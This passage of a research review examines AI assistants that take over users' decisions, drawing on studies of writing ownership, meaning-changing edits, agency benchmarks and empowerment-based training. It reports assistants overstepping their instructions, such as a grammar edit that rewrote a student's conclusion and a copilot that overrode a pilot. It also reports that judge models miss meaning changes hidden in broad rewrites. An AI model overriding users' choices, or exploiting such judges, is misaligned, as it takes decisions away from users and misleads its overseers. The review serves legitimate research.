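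In their follow-up, Joshi and Vogel tried to encourage longer prompts without requiring them. People who wrote a short prompt had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Among 29 participants, the median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 with the button and 48 with the slider. Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone used the ordinary interface first.

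Ownership correlated weakly with the number of words (0.28) and more strongly with mental effort (0.50). A second experiment, with 30 other people, is consistent with this. Its interface also showed AI-written questions about how to expand the prompt. With the button or the slider, prompts reached about 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than it had been without the questions. Perhaps people thought less for themselves when the AI suggested what to add.

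One participant felt closer to the story after moving the slider because "I sort of had to work for it". The slider didn't affect the story, so even effort that changes nothing may increase the feeling of ownership. A designer could exploit this to make writers feel more ownership without giving them any more choices.

Writers' sense of ownership may depend more on the order of work than on the share they contribute. One participant in *PeerPen* wanted to reverse that order. Another estimated that they and the AI had each contributed about half of the effort, and felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a response first and used the AI to strengthen it. This may be because the first draft settles most of the choices, so whoever comes second mainly reacts to them. These were interview comments, though, and no experiment discussed here held the share constant while changing the order.

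### Edits that change the meaning

Writing a draft before using an assistant protects the writer's choices only if the assistant then leaves them alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants do so, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for several kinds of edit, including a general revision, minimal edits and grammar corrections alone.

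They then used a language model to represent each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, even when told to make minimal edits or fix the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronoun use by 31% to 56% and increased adjective use by 40% to 87%. The students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5%.

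In one essay, a student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to edit the grammar, it deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The original sentence was already grammatical. The student had chosen to be tentative, and the edit overrode that choice, just as the coding assistant overrode the choice of cents.

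The measurements have limits. Distance between points can reflect a change in style as well as meaning. The expert comments sometimes asked for new content, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar. But the comments don't seem to explain the whole effect, since the models shifted the essays' emotional tone even more without them. All three models were also among their companies' smaller ones, and stronger models may edit more carefully.

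The results resemble over-editing in code, but the baseline is weaker because nobody knows the smallest edit that would be enough for an essay. The researchers used the students' own revisions as the baseline, and a student who changed little may have been tired rather than satisfied with the draft.

A company that wanted to train assistants to preserve meaning might use another model to check the edits. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) found that such checks can fail when an assistant rewrites heavily. Kaliutau planted one change in each text to how certain, frequent or precise a claim was. In the developer's announcement, for example, "the app may prevent arguments" could become "the app prevents arguments". Kaliutau gave four judge models either the planted change alone or the same changed sentence inside a broader rewrite.

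The broader rewrite increased the judges' rate of wrongly approving the change by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist of the claims to verify reduced wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met all the standards Kaliutau had set in advance, but the effects went in the same direction for every judge. If a company used such a judge as a reward without a checklist, the assistants that rewrote the most would be the best at getting changes of meaning approved.

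### Who counts as the author in law

US copyright law also depends on who made the expressive choices. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of what an AI generates. A prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system determines how the output expresses them. Revising the prompt many times doesn't change this. A person can still have copyright in her own text where it remains recognizable in the output, and in her creative arrangement or modification of AI-generated material. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author. The applicant had listed his AI system as the only author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. If the developer drafts her announcement and the assistant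 corrects it, she has still made most of the expressive choices, and her employer can own the copyright. If she supplies only a plan and approves the assistant's sentences, perhaps nobody owns the copyright in those sentences.

### Writers who only want the result

One objection is that many people care about having a good text and not about who wrote it. Participants in *Who Owns the Text?*, for example, were more satisfied with the texts they felt less attached to. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment in which people felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer but still accepted lower pay in exchange for its help. One writer told Reza and colleagues that for an unimportant email they would give the AI "almost all the work". This writer wants to delegate, and would find it a nuisance if the assistant kept stopping to ask about wording.

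The same person can want different things for different texts, though the objection is right about many of them. A literary novelist in those interviews was happy to delegate most of the writing of a research paper, where the conventions are rigid, but was least willing to delegate the sentences in fiction. Writers also delegated more when they were short of time, doubted their own skills or trusted the AI. An assistant can't learn from the research paper how much of the novel the writer wants to delegate, and a terminal success reward gives it little incentive to find out.

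Someone who cares only about the finished text may still care whether it says what they think. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI. The 27 who relied on it heavily were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had no AI, but they rated the essays less creative and much less in their own voice. The proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher among the heavy users.

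The researchers conclude that the AI-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. That may be right, but the heavy users chose how much to rely on the AI, and people without a firm opinion may have been more inclined to let it write for them. The satisfaction finding still matters for training, because a company that asked these users only whether they liked the result would not have learned that the essays no longer sounded like them.

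Experiments like these may also make writers seem more indifferent than they are. Most of them paid people to write on assigned topics, and no reader would judge those people by the text. Even so, 12 of the 55 people with access to the AI refused to let it generate any of their essay. People who write about their own lives or under their own names probably have more reason to refuse.

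## Measuring who makes the decisions, and who wants to

Whether an assistant has taken over a task depends on which decisions the user wanted to make. Most measures record only what the assistant did or how the user felt afterwards. This gap matters for training because developers can only reward what they can score. The studies below test trained assistants or observe people using them, so they can help show whether assistants take over tasks and how to detect it, but not whether a terminal success reward causes it.

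### Tests of a single reply

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviors meant to support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on purpose. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote candidate user messages, and the researchers kept 500. Each tested model replied once to each message. Another model, o3, graded each reply by starting from 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list. For example, a reply lost four points if its clarifying questions missed the most important unknown.

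Three of the six tests are relevant to task takeover.

| Test | What the simulated user writes | Average score | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | 12 older models under 10%; four newer ones from 62.2% to 81.4% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for them | 39.2% | GPT-4.1 3.5%; o3 48.8% |
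| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | GPT-5 42.9%; Claude Opus 4.1 62.0% |

The four newer models that often asked for clarification were Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and two versions of GPT-5. All four date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. Small additions to the message can also change a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on clarification, but almost any addition lowered its score, even a request to act as a helpful assistant. Products routinely add instructions like that, so the same model might ask far fewer questions in practice.

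A high clarification score also doesn't show that a model asks only when it needs to. Every message in the test lacks something important, so a model that always asked a sensible question would do well, even if it also did so when users' requests were clear.

The test of deferring decisions measures something close to the opposite of takeover. The simulated user asks the model to decide, says they will act on the answer, and gives a reason, such as stress. The model scores well if it leaves the decision with the user. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

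The user in this test has delegated the decision to the model, so a model that declines to decide is overriding the user's wish, perhaps for the user's own good. Sturgeon and colleagues intend this, because they think people shouldn't rely on current models for a decision like quitting a job after one short exchange. That seems reasonable for quitting a job, but a reward based on the same standard could teach a coding assistant to hand back choices the developer had asked it to make.

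The learning test comes closest to takeover, because the user explicitly reserves part of the work. In one message, a statistics student asks the model to walk through why a measure of fit keeps falling "without directly explaining it". The typical reply to such messages gave a detailed explanation or procedure and then stated the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest this may come from optimizing models for question answering, where stating the correct answer is the objective. That would be a small example of a reward for success causing takeover, but they had no access to the models' training, so it remains a guess.

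People also disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, an individual's grades agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The o3 grades agreed somewhat better with the human average, at 0.58. A test with one message also can't show whether an assistant still respects a user's decision ten messages after the user made it.

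### Whether the user's effort pays off

Collaborative effort scaling scores a whole conversation by how much more the user and the agent achieve together as the user puts in more effort. Shen and colleagues proposed it in their critique of agents built to finish tasks in one shot. The published version of that paper is *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

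The conversation divides into rounds at the points where the user and the agent hand over to each other. If *U*ᵢₖ is the utility reached on task *i* after round *k*, and there are *N* tasks, then

overall utility = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₖ *U*ᵢₖ

refinement gain = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (maxₖ *U*ᵢₖ − *U*ᵢ,first draft)

Suppose three drafts of a travel plan score 0.50, 0.62 and 0.55. The overall utility is the highest score, 0.62, and the refinement gain is the difference between that and the first score, 0.12, although the user ends up with the plan that scored 0.55. Because the first draft counts toward the maximum, the gain can't be negative, even if every revision makes the plan worse. A third measure, the usability drop, estimates the utility lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without progress.

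Shen and colleagues tested this on travel planning. GPT-4o played a user with private preferences, and the agent could ask about them, search for travel information and edit the plan. A language model judged utility, defined as the plan's quality, by checking the plan against common sense and the user's constraints. Effort was the number of rounds. The table compares the simpler of two collaborative agents with an agent that used the same model but worked alone.

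| Model | Working alone | First draft with user | Final plan with user | Best plan with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 |

The final plan is the fairest one to compare with the plan the agent makes alone, because the best plan is picked afterwards from several attempts. By that measure, the user's involvement slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4's plans, made almost no difference to Llama's, and made GPT-4o's and especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worse. Plans stopped improving after about five rounds. Shen and colleagues found in the logs that the collaborating GPT-4o and Llama agents tended to get stuck in loops of actions.

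The second agent had an extra step where it considered whether to involve the user at that point. With this step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final plan scored 0.637 instead of 0.441, while GPT-4o's final plan still scored lower than the plan it made alone. So a poor result in this test can be due to the software around a model as well as the model itself.

In this experiment, the user's effort counts as worthwhile only if it improves the artifact. Suppose the woman with the restaurant bill spends twenty minutes writing her rounding rule, and the function is exactly as good as the assistant's would have been. Her effort then appears to have added nothing, although she did what she wanted. Shen and colleagues say utility could also include what the user learns, and they call their set-up a deliberate oversimplification. But even a measure that included learning wouldn't record whether she got to make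 the choices she cared about.

### Asking people whether they felt in control

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people directly about control. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *decision agency*, the feeling of controlling how the work proceeds, from psychological ownership, and measures each with three statements that people rated from 1 to 7. The decision agency statements covered whether people controlled the process, whether they could choose what to use, revise or ignore, and whether the system constrained them. The ownership statements covered whether the result felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for it, and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

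The 800 participants had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food aid with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp. Everyone read the same 15 documents, but the tools differed:

- One group took notes without any AI.
- Another also had a chatbot.
- Another had a chatbot and a finished AI analysis of the case.
- The last group had a chatbot and an empty outline of the same analysis, which the AI filled in as they talked. Participants could accept or reject its later changes.

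People who used AI prepared more thoroughly, covering 3.65 percentage points more of a checklist that two experienced negotiators wrote. Their sense of ownership was 0.42 standard deviations lower, and it was lower with the two structured tools than with the chatbot alone. However, average decision agency was between 5.04 and 5.12 in all four groups.

The results support measuring control and ownership separately, but the nearly identical agency scores are hard to interpret. Everyone who received the finished analysis got the same one, written before they had asked for anything, yet they felt about as much in control as people who worked alone. They may have been right, since they were free to ignore it, or the analysis may have influenced which issues they considered without their noticing. One reason to doubt such ratings is that when Carrera and colleagues gave writers sliders that did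 nothing, most of the writers described them as important points of control.

None of the questions measured how much control participants wanted. A rating of 5 could come from someone who had exactly as much control as they wanted, or from someone who would have liked the AI to do more. The analysis included fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between the groups, so the averages may leave out people who disliked a particular tool.

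### Classifying real conversations

Shao and colleagues measured control in ordinary use without surveying users. They analyzed 249,834 conversations from two weeks of traffic on the Claude website in April and May 2026. A language model assigned each conversation to one of five levels on the *Human Agency Scale*, which runs from the AI handling the task alone to complete human involvement. They counted 72% of conversations as led by the human, all at the fourth level, "human leads, AI assists". Another 18.2% had little or no human involvement and fell in the two lowest levels. The remaining tenth fell in the third and fifth levels.

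The 72% is less reassuring than it sounds because of how the scale is worded. The instructions describe the fourth level as one where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which leaves open who makes the choices. Someone who describes a rash, answers three questions and accepts the verdict has supplied necessary input, so the conversation could count as led by the human even though the assistant made every judgment. This may partly explain why only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance fell into the two lowest levels, compared with 58.7% of those about making presentations. The bill-splitting conversation could also count as human-led, since the assistant needed the woman's description of the function before it overrode her choice of cents.

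Shao and colleagues checked the classifier only lightly. For each measure, they labeled 10 public chatbot conversations by hand. The classifier at first matched 56% of their labels, and they rewrote its instructions until it matched all of them. Because they tuned the instructions on these same examples, the final match is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate on new conversations. Privacy protections kept them from checking any of the Claude conversations directly. The data also leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which the AI does the most work by itself.

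The same study also measured what users did with the output. Most often they reworked it substantially. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks and in 13% of those with the highest stakes. These figures are closer to observable behavior but still ambiguous. A user who rewrites half of a document may be building on a draft she asked for, or may be restoring choices that the assistant had discarded.

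### Whether success and users' needs conflict

A reward for success would protect users' needs without measuring them if meeting those needs always went along with success. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored success and meeting users' needs separately for 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Each simulated user had a private card describing their needs, such as plain explanations or time to compare options. A need counted only if the user expressed it and the assistant had a chance to respond.

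Overall, the two scores were compatible. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on needs and third on task performance, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on task performance and fifth on needs. But among the 4,594 coding conversations that ended in a passing program and had a needs score, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. Many of those needs concerned explanations or the presentation of the code, so the figure doesn't measure how often assistants took over the task.

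The mathematics tasks come closer to measuring this. Some simulated students wanted hints so that they could do the reasoning themselves, and others wanted a demonstration first. All 20 models did better with the students who wanted a demonstration, averaging 86.6 against 75.3 with those who wanted hints. The gap was still 11.3 points on problems where the tutor's mathematics was correct for every kind of student. In one conversation, GPT-6 Luna set up the whole problem for a student who had asked for hints and left only the final calculation. A grade for correctness would not have detected this, because the answer was right.

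In travel planning, success and needs appeared to conflict. Each task required a choice in two categories, such as a flight and a hotel. The best option scored 1, another acceptable option 0.8, and a wrong or missing choice 0. Across 19 models, those with higher task scores tended to have lower scores for needs (rank correlation −0.63).

Deng and colleagues traced most of the correlation to one need of one type of user, who wanted a brief reason and a chance to respond before the assistant made an irrevocable choice. Removing any other need barely changed the correlation, but removing this one weakened it to −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with 19 models.

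The scoring rules explain the conflict. The assistant could record each choice only once and couldn't change it, and a choice left open earned nothing. When assistants gave the reason and waited, 32.1% of the conversations ended with no choice recorded and a score of zero. These assistants had an average task score of 50.2, compared with 69.1 for those that didn't wait. But in conversations where the assistant recorded both choices, those that waited averaged 95.2 and the others 90.9, so the assistants that waited chose at least as well. In one conversation, Kimi K3 satisfied both measures by asking for confirmation before it recorded a rental car.

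Deng and colleagues conclude that the conflict is built into their protocol, and I think that's right. It still matters because a training environment could easily have the same rule, that a choice left open earns nothing. An assistant trained on this travel score would gain by committing before the traveler was ready. ColBench has a similar rule, since a function with a gap in it fails the tests. The travel results don't show that such training has had this effect, because the study compared finished models, and their instructions didn't mention that an open choice earned nothing.

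The needs score also depends on how many needs the simulated user expresses, because it leaves out unexpressed ones. One type of traveler expressed only 8.6% of the relevant needs when GPT-6 Luna played the part and 67.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol did, though the second run also used a different assistant. With a quiet simulated user, an assistant could ignore most of what the user cared about without penalty.

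### How much control people want

Developers can want control without wanting to do everything themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares the writings of four prominent engineers who adopted coding agents early, in 2025, with a 2026 survey of practitioners. The engineers decided what a program was for, how to structure it and which technologies to use. Their agents could draft specifications or suggest alternatives, but had no authority to decide. In the survey, agents were much more involved but still basically in a supporting role, and developers still held themselves accountable for the result.

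The survey also asked developers about collaborating with an agent. The most common view was that some steps are for the human alone, some for the agent alone and some for both together, with conditions for each. On this view, an agent would be taking over if it did one of the human's steps, even if it did the step well, and it would be a nuisance if it kept asking for help with its own steps. Some developers saw collaboration more broadly, as covering the whole development process.

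Some also had personal preferences and gave no engineering reason for them. No test of the finished artifact can detect these preferences or the woman's wish to write the rounding rule herself. Ververs and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and don't claim that their respondents represent developers in general.

The type of task gives an assistant some idea of what the user wants, but not enough to rely on. In the Claude conversations, people most often left the work to the AI when they wanted a presentation, a spreadsheet or a change of file format, where mistakes are usually easy to catch. They were much more involved when troubleshooting a device or asking for advice, although the wording of the scale may exaggerate this difference. Within nearly every type of task, however, Shao and colleagues found conversations across the whole scale. *From Delegation to Action Approval*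 found much the same in its survey of developers.

Asking more questions isn't a safe default either. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer a useful answer right away. A model that guesses well gives these users what they want but scores badly on the clarification test.

### Comparing the control a user had with the control they wanted

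A measure of takeover therefore needs to record who made each decision and whether the user wanted to make it. Most of the measures above record at most one of these. PersonaChatBench comes closest to recording both, but most of the needs it covers concern how the assistant explains things. Excess edit distance, the measure of over-editing in code, shows how much an assistant changed but not whether the user cared. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next, but not whether they wanted that influence.

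With both pieces of information, researchers can count takeover separately from a second kind of mistake, which could be called *burden*, where the user has to make a decision they wanted to hand over.

Suppose the bill-splitting function involves four decisions: whether to use cents or decimals, who pays the spare cent, how to structure the loop, and how to word the error messages. The woman wants to make the first two herself and hand over the others. A colleague who needs the same function wants to hand over all four. Each could work with one of three assistants. One makes all four decisions, one asks the user about all four, and one leaves the first two to the user and makes the rest.

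| Assistant | Decisions the user made | Mistakes with the woman | Mistakes with her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything | 0 of 4 | 2 takeovers | None |
| Asks about everything | 4 of 4 | 2 burdens | 4 burdens |
| Leaves two decisions to the user | 2 of 4 | None | 2 burdens |

Both people make the same number of decisions with each assistant, so a measure based on that number would rank the assistants identically for both. The assistant that asks about everything would score highest, but it isn't the best choice for either person, and the best one for the colleague is the assistant that takes over from the woman.

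Decisions also differ in importance. The rounding rule probably matters more to the woman than the wording of an error message, so a serious version of this measure would need weights, which she would have to supply. A reward based on it would have to penalize both takeover and burden, because an assistant could avoid takeover by asking about everything or avoid burden by deciding everything itself. Someone would then have to decide how many burdens are as bad as one takeover.

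The wishes are harder to record than the decisions. Researchers could ask people before the conversation which choices they want to make, much as Wu and colleagues asked writers about their plans. For simulated users, they could put the wishes on a private card, as in PersonaChatBench. But people don't foresee every decision, and they change their minds. The woman might find the rounding rule tedious after ten minutes and ask the assistant to finish it, which would turn a reserved decision into a delegated one. Researchers would have to update the record when she changed her mind. They should count her agreement only if she gave it before the assistant wrote the rule, because otherwise an assistant could write the whole function first and treat her silence as consent.

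## Training an assistant to stop at the user's decisions

An assistant can learn to write the predictable part of a user's work and then stop, without any reward for the finished artifact. Ellis and colleagues' Empower method trains a code-completion assistant this way, and most programmers in a small study preferred that assistant to a model without this training. The experiments show that this training can work, but they don't establish whether rewarding success at the end of a task causes task takeover.

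### Measuring a person's influence

Empower takes its name from *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. They started from the idea that having more options is usually useful. In the board game Othello, for example, a player with more available moves is better off on average. But a count of moves overstates a player's influence if several moves lead to the same result, so they used *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

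*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

Here *A* is the agent's action and *S* is what the agent perceives afterwards. *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the action beforehand, and *H*(*A* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once *S* is known. Empowerment is the largest *I*(*A*; *S*) the agent could reach by varying its actions. It is zero if the actions make no perceptible difference.

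Suppose the woman with the restaurant bill can type one of two rounding rules, charging the spare cent to the first person or to the last. If her rule stays in the program, a reader can tell from the code which one she chose, and her empowerment over the rule is one bit. It falls to zero if an assistant always changes the rule to "first", because the code is then the same whatever she typed.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to any other reward an assistant has, such as one for avoiding collisions. In one example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end or clear a path. Clearing the path lets the person decide where to go, and the robot doesn't need to know the destination.

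In a simulated version, movable blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that chose between two possible destinations always succeeded when the person's actual destination was one of the two, but in only 55% of trials when it wasn't. The empowerment assistant, which didn't know the goal, succeeded in every trial, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding a rough estimate of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. But a reward for empowerment can also cause takeover. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Hovering scored well because a stable craft is easy to steer, even though the pilot wanted to land.

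The original measure covers everything a person could do, which is hard to compute. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually tends to do:

ℰ = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)]

where *a*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the situation at that step, *s*⁺ is a later situation, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the woman charges the first person in 90% of her programs, her original empowerment over the rule is still one bit, because she could choose either. Her effective empowerment is only 0.47 bits, because her choice is easy to guess. The change lets researchers estimate influence from recorded behavior, but it also means that a decision counts for less when the person makes it the same way each time.

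Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum on how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all situations and that every situation can be reached. Real goals are much more concentrated, since hardly anyone wants a bill-splitting function that charges random amounts. They also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, a family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having the child. Their experiments used only simulated people.

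### How Empower chooses where to stop

Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer has little influence while writing code that anyone could have predicted, so an assistant may as well write it. The training examples come from existing programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows, given only the code before it.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold.
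4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation.

The *surprise* of a token is −log₂ of its probability, so a certain token has a surprise of 0 and a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit. If *x* is the code before the cut and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens after it, the length of the training example is

*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ *p*(*y*₁ … *y*ᵢ | *x*) < *η*

A threshold *η* of 0.32 is the same as requiring the whole continuation to have a probability above about 0.80. The table shows how this works for four tokens.

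| Token | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.30 |

The assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the user.

In the bill-splitting program, the existing code stores money in cents, so another line in cents is easy to predict, and the assistant would probably write one. The rounding rule is harder to predict because it varies between programs, so the assistant would tend to stop there. It would respect both of her decisions without anyone having labeled them as hers. Step 2 matters because if the language model could also read a task description that specified the rounding rule, the rule would become predictable and the assistant would learn to write it.

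Surprise adds up over tokens, so the assistant also stops in places where the user has nothing to decide. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the total surprise passes 0.32 after 22 tokens. A stop in the middle of routine code inconveniences the user only slightly.

The method needs only text, not tests, ratings or conversations with users. Ellis and colleagues describe that text as written by humans, but in their experiments a language model wrote it. They paired each of 4,138 problems from the programming site Codeforces with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B, without checking whether the solutions worked.

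### What the mathematics guarantees

To connect surprise with empowerment, Ellis and colleagues consider a single token. If *x* is the text so far, *a* is the next token the user would write and *f* is the later text, the user's effective empowerment at that point is

*I*(*a*; *f* | *x*) = *H*(*a* | *x*) − *H*(*a* | *f*, *x*) ≤ *H*(*a* | *x*)

The inequality holds because uncertainty is never negative. The user's influence through the next token can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the token is nearly certain, she loses almost no influence in this sense when the assistant writes it.

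The guarantee doesn't work in the other direction, because a token can be very uncertain and still make no difference. The woman might be equally likely to name a variable "share" or "portion", and the function would behave the same way with either name. If *f* is only the code that comes later and never mentions the variable, the name has no influence on it, and the bound of one bit is far too high. If *f* includes the name, the bound is exact, but only because the measure counts the choice of name as a full bit of influence, the same as an even choice between two rounding rules.

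The algorithm also replaces the uncertainty about a token with the surprise of the token that appears in the training program. Suppose 90% of programs charge the spare cent to the first person. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which is above the threshold of 0.32. But the surprise is only 0.15 bits in a program that charges the first person, which is below the threshold, and at least 3.3 bits in a program that charges somebody else. The assistant would learn to write "first" from nine out of ten programs and to stop from the other one, so in practice it would probably write "first".

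The derivation also doesn't show that stopping there gives the user the most influence over the whole program, because it covers only her next token. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of the uncertainty rough and defend it by saying that it works well in practice.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested a continuation, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to 10 tokens. The 554 problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. A program succeeded only if it passed every test.

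One baseline assistant learned from the same programs but always wrote the next 20 tokens. Both assistants learned by imitation, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of choosing where to stop. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Assistant model | Simulated programmer | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
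| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

According to the original abstract, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Only one of these six comparisons shows a gain of about that size, from 9.7% to 28.2%. The other gains range from 31% to 151%, and all six average about 107%. In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ellis and colleagues still report the user study but omit the 192% figure.

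A doubling is still a large effect, but part of it may come from a weak baseline, since training on the next 20 tokens made the assistant worse than the untrained model in all three tests with the larger programmer. In one of those tests, Empower's lead over an untrained Qwen3-8B limited to 10 tokens (21.8% against 19.8%) could be due to chance.

These tests measure success and provide little evidence about whose choices went into the program. The simulated programmer had no preferences about the code, and its instructions were to accept any useful, bug-free suggestion and never to reject one for being minor.

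The simulated programmer was also a larger model than the assistant and could read the problem, while the assistant saw only the code. Leaving the hard parts to the better-informed partner naturally helps. If the assistant were the stronger partner, as today's best models often are, stopping for the user might lower the success rate.

Ellis and colleagues also report a score that values a correct program less the more the programmer had to read and write. Each token written counts five times as much as each token read. Empower did best on this score too, but the score would fall if a programmer wrote her own rounding rule because she wanted to.

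### A study with 18 programmers

The study with real people was double-blind. Each of 18 participants worked on one of two short Python problems, a game on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on it alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

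| Measure | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not (*p* = 0.24). When asked which assistant's work they had to delete less often, 17 of the 18 participants chose Empower.

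Multiplying the figures in the table suggests that participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions had average length, Empower contributed less than half as much text as the other assistant. Participants therefore seem to have preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program, which fits the idea that they wanted to keep some of the work. They may also have disliked reading so many bad suggestions, since they rejected more than 90% from either assistant.

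The comparison can't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the Empower assistant had also been trained on thousands of programs, unlike its rival, and made shorter, less frequent suggestions. The assistant trained on the next 20 tokens would have been a better comparison, but the study didn't include it. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on terminal success, so the 78% isn't evidence that Empower avoids a harm caused by success training.

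The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues set *η* to 4, which only requires a continuation's probability to be above about 0.06. The assistant in the earlier example would then write the fourth token as well. If all the other tokens were certain, it could make three fifty-fifty choices before stopping. Participants in the pilot tended to prefer this version, which had learned to make quite a few uncertain choices for them.

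The questionnaire also didn't ask about control or ownership, and enjoyment is a poor substitute for either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, the assistant wrote an entire personal message and the user apparently sent it word for word. Users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential for disempowerment. The deletions in the programming study are better evidence than the users' preference, because deleting accepted code at least shows that the user didn't want it.

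### Choices that are easy to predict

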